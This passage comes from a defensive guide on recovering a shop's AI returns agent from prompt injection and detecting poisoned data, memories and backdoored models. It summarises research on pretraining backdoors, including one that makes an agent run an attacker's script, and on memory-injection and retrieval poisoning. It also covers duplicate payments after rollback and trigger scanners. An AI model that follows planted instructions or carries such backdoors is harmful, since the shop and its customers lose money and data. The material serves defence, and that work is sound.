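The shop can't restore the payment company's database, but it can hold an action back until someone has checked it (staging) or follow the action with another that offsets it (a compensating action). *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Its software delays the actions it can hold back, and all irreversible ones, until the whole task is ready to take effect. Reversible actions that can't wait go out at once, and the software tries to reverse them if the task fails. *Cordon* (2026) also requires a check that the task still fits the user's intent, the agent's authority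 and the organisation's policy before its actions are released.

Staging can reduce the shop's largest loss a great deal. Suppose the payment program holds every refund for *h* hours, and staff freeze the queue when they stop the agent. The hold takes *h* hours off the time in the shop's loss formula, so the attacker receives at most

*r* × *c* × (*d* + *s* − *h*),

or nothing if *h* is at least *d* + *s*. The fast attack that could cost £3,500 takes 3.5 hours to detect and stop, so a four-hour hold reduces the loss to zero. An attacker who takes only four refunds an hour, and whom a clerk finds and stops after 12.5 hours, would get £1,700 instead of £2,500. A 24-hour hold would stop both. Customers would hardly notice the extra day, since card refunds often take several days anyway. But a hold is useless against an attack that nobody detects, because the attacker just gets his money a day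 later.

Once the money has gone, the shop has to rely on compensating steps, such as asking the payment company to reverse a refund or writing to a customer who received false advice. Neither truly undoes the action, because the attacker may have emptied his account and the customer may have thrown the vase away. Ding and colleagues point out that commitments to outsiders often cannot literally be undone.

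A compensating action can also do harm. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under strict permissions, requires separate authorisation for each compensating action. Without that, an attacker could hijack the returns agent and have it "reverse" refunds that honest customers were owed.

### How a restored agent pays twice

Suppose the agent refunds £38 for the vase on order 4417 and crashes before saving a record of the payment. The software restores the agent to its last checkpoint, which still shows the refund as approved but unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

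Payment companies guard against accidental repeats by paying only once when two requests carry the same identifier. This works for ordinary programs, which resend exactly the same request. A language model agent restored to an earlier checkpoint writes the request afresh and may invent a new identifier, so the payment can go through twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank, placing the checkpoint just before a transfer. The agent paid twice in all ten runs in which it was restored to the checkpoint, and in none of the ten runs without a restoration.

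Ding and colleagues describe rollback as a new attack surface, since an attacker can trigger it on purpose. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The payment service was not compromised, but the attacker controlled the service that issued receipts and made it return an error after the payment. LangGraph had saved a record of the user's approval but not of the payment, so recovery produced a second payment under the same approval.

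An attack on another agent, Hermes, used a malicious "skill", a set of instructions that the agent loads for a task. The agent removed malware from some code and ran a security check, which the cleaned code passed. The skill then caused a failure, and the user rolled the files back, which restored the malware but left the passing result in the conversation. The agent then released the infected code.

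Wu and colleagues also restored agents from random checkpoints in 1,735 runs on five frameworks. In 67% of runs, the restored system lacked something that later steps needed. Only 2.3% involved an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of, but few of these tasks used outside services. The researchers therefore built 96 workflows that did, with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the agent acted before saving, which can lead it to repeat an action, and in 93 when it saved first, which can lead it to skip an action it never carried out.

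Since neither order works, the shop needs a record of payments that a rollback doesn't touch. Its payment program could work like this:

1. The program builds the identifier from facts that don't change, such as "ticket 812, order 4417, refund". The model has no part in this.
2. Before paying, the program writes the identifier in a permanent log.
3. It sends the identifier with the payment and logs the result.
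4. If a restored agent requests the same refund, the program finds the identifier and returns the old result without paying.
5. If the log contains an attempt but no result, the program asks the payment company what happened, and pays nothing until it knows.

*Agent libOS* has a rule like the last step. When an action's outcome is unknown, the rule blocks any automatic repeat until there is enough evidence to determine the outcome.

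Approvals belong in the permanent log too. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, rewinding an agent restored a single-use approval that it had already used. A server that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted it again in both attempts, but a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

The researchers propose having a second model check each request made after a restoration against the log. It would return the old result for a repeated request and block one that differed in substance, such as by naming a new recipient. They haven't tested this, and they concede that an attacker might mislead the second model. A refund has so few fields that the shop can compare them with ordinary software instead.

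### Text that survives in the cache

When a model reads a conversation, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for each token. Servers often cache these so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step. If the shop deletes the hidden paragraph but continues the same session, the model may keep using the paragraph's cached keys and values, even though anyone checking the conversation would find nothing wrong.

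Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the effect in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. Their agent had to send a sensitive document and was allowed to send it only to the finance desk. Earlier in the session, a retrieved document, tool result or user message had named a recipient chosen by the attacker, and the application had rejected and deleted that text. The researchers then gave the model identical text in two conditions, continuing from the old cache in one and from a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation in the other.

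The researchers tested seven open models with three sources for the deleted text and three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 cases. The models sent the document to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Two models failed in all nine of their cases with the old cache, and three failed in none. In a further test, the researchers replaced the attacker's words in the cache with neutral ones of the same length, and all 25 failures disappeared.

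The same 25 cases also failed when the researchers left the attacker's text in the conversation. The cache therefore keeps an injection working after its text is deleted, but doesn't make a model easier to mislead. Telling the model to distrust rejected content did not solve this problem. All seven models are fairly small, so the leading models may well fail less often.

Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to before the rejected text, and loading an earlier copy each worked. Some servers, such as vLLM, reuse cached numbers only for text in the new request, so they don't have this problem. Zhang and Yang couldn't tell whether companies that rent out models keep caches their customers can't see. The returns desk should start a new session after any attack and send the cleaned conversation in full. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which session and cache each rollback used, or noting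 that the server doesn't report this.

### Tracing a false note

The agent may already have used the attacker's false note. For example, it might have approved two claims without photographs because of the note, then written in a monthly summary that the customer was reliable. Deleting the note would leave the approvals and the summary in place. A filter on incoming tickets won't catch the summary either, because text that has entered an agent's memory counts as trusted internal material, as *Zombie Agents* (2026) explains. A correction made in conversation may not last. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a relapse, in which an agent accepts a correction but later retrieves the malicious memory and follows it again.

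Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, trace what came from a bad memory.

1. As the agent works, software records which memories, messages and tool results each step used.
2. Once someone has identified a false memory, the software follows these records forward to everything that depended on it.
3. It keeps any step or note that also has support from an unaffected source.
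4. It deletes the false memory, sets aside derived notes that repeat its false details, and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer.

The researchers tested this on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, and identified the false memories for each method. They then checked whether the same failure came back when the agent used the repaired memory again.

| Method | Cases repaired | Repaired cases that failed again | Model calls per case |
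|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Ask a model what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace, then rerun only the necessary steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then rerun every step possible | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

After an attack, the shop should prefer the last method, since 18 extra model calls cost little compared with another false refund. These results may not fully apply to attacks, because only 42 of the 150 cases involved a poisoned memory. The others involved mistakes such as out-of-date entries, which caused much of the recurrence.

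The third step of the tracing method is also lenient. One unaffected source is enough to save a note, even if that source supports only part of it, so an attacker could protect a lie by attaching it to a fact. *memorywire* (2026) tested this kind of entry by planting 30 hostile entries of five kinds in an agent's memory and comparing seven ways of cleaning it. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best and removed four of the five kinds. No automatic method could remove instructions embedded in genuine notes from trusted sources without destroying good notes. At the returns desk, such a note might read "Moved to Leeds in March, exempt from photographs". *memorywire* sets these entries aside for a person to review.

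All of these methods need good records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory with its source, how far to trust it, whether it is still valid and what has used it. Summaries tend to lose this information. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of models and memory systems, merging memories dropped the limits on how the agent could use a claim. Storing a label with each memory prevented the resulting unauthorised actions.

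Rewriting every entry derived from a false one can be slow in a large memory. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), this took an average of 10.8 rewrites per test episode. The paper also tests early cutoff, a rule that needs fewer rewrites. It first rewrites the entries derived directly from the false one, then continues past a rewritten entry only if it differs from the old version.

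The returns desk has a simpler option because its notes are short and it keeps the original tickets. It can restore a copy of the notes from before the attacker's first ticket, then have the agent rebuild the later notes from everyone else's tickets. It still needs the usage records to find the two claims the agent approved because of the false note. The policy store and the classifier also need clean copies, but restoring them is a separate job.

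### What nobody can undo

El Hamraoui and colleagues call a change irreversible if nothing available to the agent at recovery time can restore the previous state. A leaked address is the clearest case at the returns desk. The shop can only warn the customer, and only if its log records whose address was leaked.

For each action, the shop should ask whether it sends information outside the shop, as well as whether it changes anything. Actions that only read can still leak data. Loading an image from a website is technically a read, but the EchoLeak attack used one to send out stolen data.

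Recovery can't reduce this kind of harm, so the shop has to limit the agent's actions in advance. Besides opening only one customer's record per ticket, the shop's software should send replies only to the address on that record. The shop can also copy Planarian's rule and have its software refuse any other action without a known way to reverse it, unless a clerk approves. A short hold on outgoing email would let staff delete a message before it is sent.

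### The completed entry for prompt injection

The shop's requirement entry for the hidden paragraph can now cover recovery in full, with one change to an earlier answer. The trusted state was the last copy of the notes from before the first false refund, but an attacker may plant a note long before he uses it. The copy should instead come from before his first ticket, so the shop has to keep its nightly copies for months. The loss limit stays at £3,500, even with a 24-hour hold on refunds, in case the hold fails.

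| Field | Hidden paragraph in a ticket |
|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter | The text of any ticket and, through it, the agent's notes, replies and refund requests |
| What must not happen | False refunds above the loss limit; false notes that survive recovery; two payments for one refund; a customer's data reaching anyone else |
| Detection signal and deadline | Ten or more refunds in two hours with no photograph on file, known to the duty clerk within 3 hours; a comparison of refunds with photographs every 12 hours |
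| Limits in place beforehand | £50 a refund, 20 refunds an hour and a 24-hour hold; one customer's record per ticket; plain-text replies, only to the address on file |
| Largest tolerable loss | £3,500 in refunds; no leaked records |
| Recovery deadline | Clerks paying refunds by hand within 1 hour of the alarm; agent back within 2 working days |
| Trusted state to return to | Notes from before the attacker's first ticket; the last approved version of the agent, in a new session |
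| What never rolls back | The payment log, used approvals and the audit log |
| Repairs | Quarantine the attacker's tickets; cancel held refunds and seek reversal of paid ones; rebuild later notes from other customers' tickets; review every decision that used a false note |
| What nobody can undo | Leaked data, and money the attacker has already withdrawn; staff warn the customers affected |
| Person responsible | Head of customer service; the duty clerk at night |
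| Test of the limits | In a copy of the system, a script replaces the agent and requests £50 refunds as fast as it can, with the hold switched off. Pass: payments stop at or below £3,500 and staff meet both recovery deadlines |
| Test of the notes | A tester plants a false note, lets the agent make two decisions with it, and starts recovery. Pass: nothing based on the note remains, and staff receive a list with both decisions on it |
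| Test for repeated payments | A tester stops the system after a refund goes out but before the log records the result, then restores the agent. Pass: the customer receives one payment |

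## Detecting poisoned data and models

The shop can restore its policy store or classifier from a clean copy only if it knows which copies are clean. A hijacked agent leaves false refunds in the log, but a poisoned model can behave normally for months until somebody uses the trigger. The shop therefore has to check the data before training, the model after training, and the system's behaviour once customers are using it.

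### Four points of entry

Attackers can add poison at four points, which differ in the access they require and in how soon the effect appears.

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | When the effect appears | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the mass of text from which a language model first learns | The ability to publish on web pages that developers collect | After the developer has trained and released the model | The model behind the agent |
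| Fine-tuning data and user feedback, which adapt a trained model to a job | A way to contribute examples or ratings, as a contractor or customer | After the next training run | Blue dots in past claims |
| Documents the model retrieves | Write access to one source that the model searches | At the next question that matches the document | False page in the policy store |
| An agent's stored memory | An ordinary conversation with the agent | When the agent next retrieves the memory | False note about photographs |

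User feedback counts as fine-tuning data because developers train on it. If the shop retrained its agent on the replies that customers rated highest, a group of attackers could teach it to waive the photograph requirement by giving top ratings to every reply that did so.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples for a large model as for a small one. Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made larger models look safer because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more of it.

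Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This backdoor is harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

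The study measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones, and writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that attackers' main difficulty is getting any particular document into a developer's training set, rather than writing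 enough documents.

### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is to poison training data with comments posted under web articles. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers train, and found comment sections on 3.4%. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages, which automated software could do.

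Poisoned data may not have a lasting effect on a model. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, but models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%.

A more dangerous backdoor showed the opposite trend. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. In the other, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker.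 This table gives the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. A mild preference between two companies may be easier to remove, because clean fine-tuning data contains many opinions and comparisons but nothing about the trigger.

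The attack needed about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents are not always enough to create a backdoor, though even a 1.4% success rate would be serious in an agent with access to a company's computers.

The evidence conflicts on whether poisoning during fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and found that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the attack. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the share mattered for a subtler attack, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

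*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) showed that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't.

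The proposed explanation is that "Michael" and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so a model trained only on those lists has no reason to link German to the name rather than the task. Adding clean lists, which contain the task without the German, would lead the model to link German to the name. A shop therefore can't establish that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone, and it can't count on honest claims to cancel the effect of dishonest ones.

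### Poisoned documents and memories

Poisoning a document store requires no training. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) attacked systems that look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A planted text must match the question well enough for the search to find it, and must lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack produced the chosen answer for 97% of the target questions, although the attacker couldn't see inside the system. Rewording and checking for unnatural text were not sufficient defences. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one planted text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks.

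A large document store gives little protection against poisoning, because the model reads only the few documents that best match the question. A false page headed "Do I need to send a photograph of a returned phone?" would probably outrank the shop's real policy, because it is worded more like a customer's question.

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without write access if the agent saves its own experience. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only asks questions of an agent that stores past questions with its reasoning and reuses them as examples.

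1. He asks a harmless question and adds a prompt that leads the agent to write extra reasoning steps, which connect the question to the harmful result he wants.
2. The agent saves the question and its reasoning.
3. He repeats the question with a shorter and shorter prompt, until the saved record looks like an ordinary exchange.
4. Another user asks something similar. The agent retrieves the record and copies its reasoning.

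The paper reports a high attack success rate across several kinds of agent and recommends keeping each user's memories separate. The returns desk already does this. Each of its notes is about one customer, so a false note can affect only the attacker's own claims. The desk would lose that protection if the agent could consult similar tickets from other customers.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 683 papers, separates permission to store something from permission to let it influence an action. Suppose a clerk waives the photograph requirement for one damaged parcel and the agent records this correctly. If a monthly summary shortens the note to "photographs not required", the agent now has a false rule, even though nobody attacked it. A check on new notes would pass the original, so the shop also has to check summaries and any note the agent is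 about to use as grounds for a refund.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the shop sets aside 1,000 past photographs each month, half of damaged goods and half of intact ones, and tests the retrained classifier on them. The attacker's dotted photographs are in the training data but not in the test set. The results might look like this.

| Test | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
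|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test photographs | 950 correct | 950 correct |
| 100 intact goods without a dot | 5 judged damaged | 5 judged damaged |
| The same 100 with a blue dot added | 5 judged damaged | 80 judged damaged |

Only the last row reveals the backdoor, and the shop can't run that test without knowing about the dot. A larger test set wouldn't help much. If one photograph in 1,000 showed an intact item with a dot, the mistake would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.7.

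Clarke and colleagues produced the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to the corner of each, and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier mistook 9.8% of patched images of those four digits for a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%, yet the classifier almost never made this mistake on digits without a patch.

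The shop's attacker has a harder job because his photographs show real damage. The classifier can learn to rely on the cracks instead of the dots, and legitimate photographs of cracked goods make this more likely.

Language models can also score well on tests and still be unsafe. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

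### Checks before training

A provenance record lists the source of each piece of training data. For every photograph, the shop could store the claim number, the customer's account, the date, the person or program that chose the label, and a fingerprint of the file (a short number computed from its contents). If 25 of the month's photographs of broken headphones came from three accounts opened in the same week, a clerk could investigate without knowing anything about a trigger. This works only if the attacker reuses accounts or leaves some other trace that links the photographs.

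Dataset publishers can also compute a fingerprint of their data and sign it with a secret key, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that it still matches the fingerprint. This check needs no assumption about the trigger either. It should catch any change made after signing, but it can't detect poison that was already present. Signing is particularly useful for datasets that consist only of web addresses. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers could buy lapsed addresses on such a list and put new content there, which a fingerprint of each original page would expose.

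Duplicate checks depend on the attacker repeating the same material. Graf and colleagues added one to their simulated filters, but it removed no additional poison because each planted comment was on a different page. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poison across 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles. Much of it stated the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a repair. For file paths, this worked far better than fake conversations, which succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model. It also left no unusual format for a filter to find.

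Outlier checks assume that poisoned examples differ from the rest of the data, and look for those that do. Draganov and colleagues designed an attack to defeat these checks. For example, they told a model to love the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions briefly, then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country. The remaining answers included text such as "A software intermediary", in reply to a question about what an API is. Models trained on these answers still came to favour the United Kingdom.

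None of the 11 checks they tried stopped the attack consistently. These included

- counting unusual words, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless examples,
- four statistical methods that look for clusters or outliers among embeddings,
- a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and
- a classifier trained on known poison, which identified the type of example correctly about 30% of the time when guessing would give 20%.

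Having another model reword every answer also failed. The researchers confirmed that some of these checks do stop older, cruder attacks. Unless they state otherwise, their training sets were entirely poisoned, which few real attackers could arrange.

False alarms matter less in filtering training data than they do for live tickets. A filter that wrongly discards 5% of a 52,000-example dataset loses 2,600 usable examples, but nobody has to review them. Missed poison is the bigger problem. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90%, 250 remain, which was enough for the attack to succeed in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

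### Searching a trained model for a trigger

An organisation that downloads a model from a public library can inspect the model but not its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for inspecting such models. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text, and on backdoored models memorising the poisoned text especially well.

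1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often recites poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger makes the answer more predictable and very different from the normal one. The model also processes the trigger largely in isolation, with little influence from the trigger on how it reads the rest of the question.
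4. It tests the ten best phrases. If any changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

In tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

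Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others on the models with the fixed sentence. The table gives the results for two of the four model families.

| Scanner | What it assumes | Found in Phi-4-mini | Found in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | The trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised | 100% | 83% |
| BAIT | The backdoor always produces the same response | 92% | 77% |
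| ICLScan | The defender knows the attacker's intended response | 33% | 42% |

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time. An attacker who knew this could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The last step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for security flaws in code, so detecting a backdoor that approved refunds would need a third. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check models that a company rents over the internet. It also says that nobody has yet tried the scanner on models that handle images. The returns desk could use it on a downloaded language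 model but not on its damage classifier.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether models reproduce their poisoned training data, using a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the bad action and wants to find the condition that causes it, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods recovered the condition in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

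*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a fixed formula that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the fine-tuned model's parameters, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The formula failed on eight models trained to evade it. Their parameters still contained signs of the trigger, but the formula no longer ranked it first overall.

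### Signs of poison in use

Activation classifiers can also detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested simple classifiers on models with deliberately planted backdoors. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, the classifiers ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. Some of these classifiers were trained on general pairs of statements that didn't contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but its researchers knew the trigger and used it to choose which internal signals to examine.

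Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a defender won't have these. The objection is strong when a model is checked before release but weaker when it is monitored in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. But triggers are rare, so most alarms could still be false.

*RevPRAG* (2024) uses activations to recognise answers based on poisoned retrieved documents. A shop without access to activations can test whether an answer depends on one document. The software answers the question again without each document in turn, and flags the original answer if one omission reverses it. This would expose a single false page that says phones need no inspection. It would miss five false pages that agree with one another, as in *PoisonedRAG*, unless the software left out all the pages from one source together. It would also flag many correct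 answers, because the real rule on phones may well appear on only one page. The shop could limit reviews to flagged answers that depend on a recent page or one from the shared folder.

A sudden change in a classifier's results on one topic is another sign of poisoning, but a careful attacker can keep the change small. Suppose the shop normally gets 50 claims a month for £40 headphones, and the classifier finds damage in 60% of them. An attacker adds ten dotted photographs of intact pairs, and the classifier finds damage in all ten. The rate rises to 40 of 60 claims, or 67%. Honest customers alone would produce a rate at least that high about 18% of the time, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the attack would also go off every few months without one.

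Monthly retraining allows a better comparison, because the shop can run an old classifier and the new one on the same incoming photographs and check only those on which they disagree. If the two disagree on 2% of 4,500 monthly claims for ordinary reasons, a clerk has 90 photographs to check, plus the ten with dots. Ten intact pairs of headphones with the same blue dot should stand out among 100 pictures. The shop doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but a person has to be able to see it, and the old classifier must date from before the first dotted claim.

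The shop can also monitor an agent's final action. Hu and colleagues recommend this as the more practical defence, because a backdoored agent has to issue its command whatever triggered it. The refund checks the shop built against prompt injection therefore also work against a poisoned model, if they run outside the model.

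## Limiting and removing the effects of poisoned data

Some poisoned photographs will get past every check, so the shop needs to limit how much harm a few of them can do and be able to remove their effects later. One way to limit the harm is to divide the training data among many models, so that each poisoned photograph can affect only one of them.

### Dividing the data among voters

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Their method has three steps.

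1. Software computes a number from each training record and uses it to assign the record to one of *k* groups.
2. It trains a separate model on each group.
3. When a new photograph arrives, every model votes, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting a training record changes one group, and therefore one vote at most. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. Suppose the leader has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *n*<sub>2</sub>. After *p* such changes, the leader still has at least *n*<sub>1</sub> − *p* votes and the runner-up has at most *n*<sub>2</sub> + *p*. If ties go to the leader, it keeps winning as long as

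*p* ≤ (*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>) / 2.

The guarantee is therefore half the gap, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the gap shrinks by one before the halving.

Suppose the returns desk has 100 models and a customer sends a picture of an intact laptop. Seventy models vote "intact", 20 vote "damaged" and 10 vote "unclear", and the shop has decided that "intact" wins ties. An attacker who added 25 photographs to the training data could at worst produce a 45–45 tie, so the answer would still be "intact". With 26 photographs, the attacker might make "damaged" win by 46 to 44. The shop can do this calculation with the votes it sees, even if the training data is already poisoned. If the vote is 70 to 20 and the attacker added no more than 25 photographs, models trained without them would also have answered "intact".

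Altering an existing record can do more damage than adding one, because the altered record may move to a different group and so change two models. A 70–20 vote then withstands only 12 alterations, compared with 25 if records stay in the same group when their contents change. The shop could keep them in the same group by assigning groups by the customer's email address. All of one account's photographs would then go to the same model, so an attacker with three accounts could change at most three votes, however many pictures he sent.

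### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three sets of images.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or deleted records withstood, for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
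| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to recognise that 20 examples per model are enough. For harder images, using more models can weaken both the guarantee and the accuracy, because poorly trained models disagree, which narrows the gap between classes.

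A variant of the method divides only the labels among the models and trains each model on all the images. It scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with 50 models. Its guarantee covers only false labels, so it does not apply to the blue-dot attack, in which all the labels are correct.

Defences that divide the training data among several models may be hard to improve on by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproven conjecture, which implies that such defences are within a constant factor of the best possible if each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible.

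The method suits a small image classifier much better than a large language model. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. The developer would have to train each model on a five-hundredth of the text and run all of them for every answer. Counting votes would also be difficult, since two models can give the same answer in different words.

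### Answering from each document separately

The same idea works better for documents that a language model retrieves, because it then needs only one model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers.

When the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, the software can count its answer from each page as a vote. Suppose the search returns ten pages, one of them malicious. Of the nine genuine pages, six lead to the answer "inspect the phone", two to "no inspection" and one to no answer. The malicious page can add one vote for "no inspection", which still loses by 6 to 3. Each malicious page can reduce the lead by only one vote, because it can't change what the model concludes from another page. The answer is therefore safe whenever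 the lead among the genuine pages is larger than the number of malicious ones.

For free text, RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each answer, keep those that appear in enough answers, and have the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. It counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating "no inspection" fifty times on a page doesn't give the phrase more weight. Another version computes the model's probabilities for each possible next word given each document, then adds them up across documents.

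Xiang and colleagues tested small models with ten retrieved passages. For 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, they could prove that no single malicious passage would make the answer wrong. For short free-text answers, the share was 26% to 38%. Measured protection was better than the proven minimum. In one test, prompt injection succeeded on 97% of questions without the defence and on 12% with the keyword version. When there was no attack, the defence usually reduced accuracy only slightly on questions with short answers. Responses took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defence as without it.

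*PRA-RAG* (2026) argues that generating so many answers is inefficient and proposes combining the retrieved texts before the model answers. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that the model still reads the raw malicious text, so it uses software to turn each passage into structured claims before the model reads it.

A more basic problem for the returns desk is that RobustRAG needs useful genuine pages to outnumber malicious ones, and the shop's rule on phones may appear on only one page. RobustRAG's voting suits web search, where many independent sites answer the same question, but a shop with one official policy does better to control who can publish it.

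### Releasing a new model in stages

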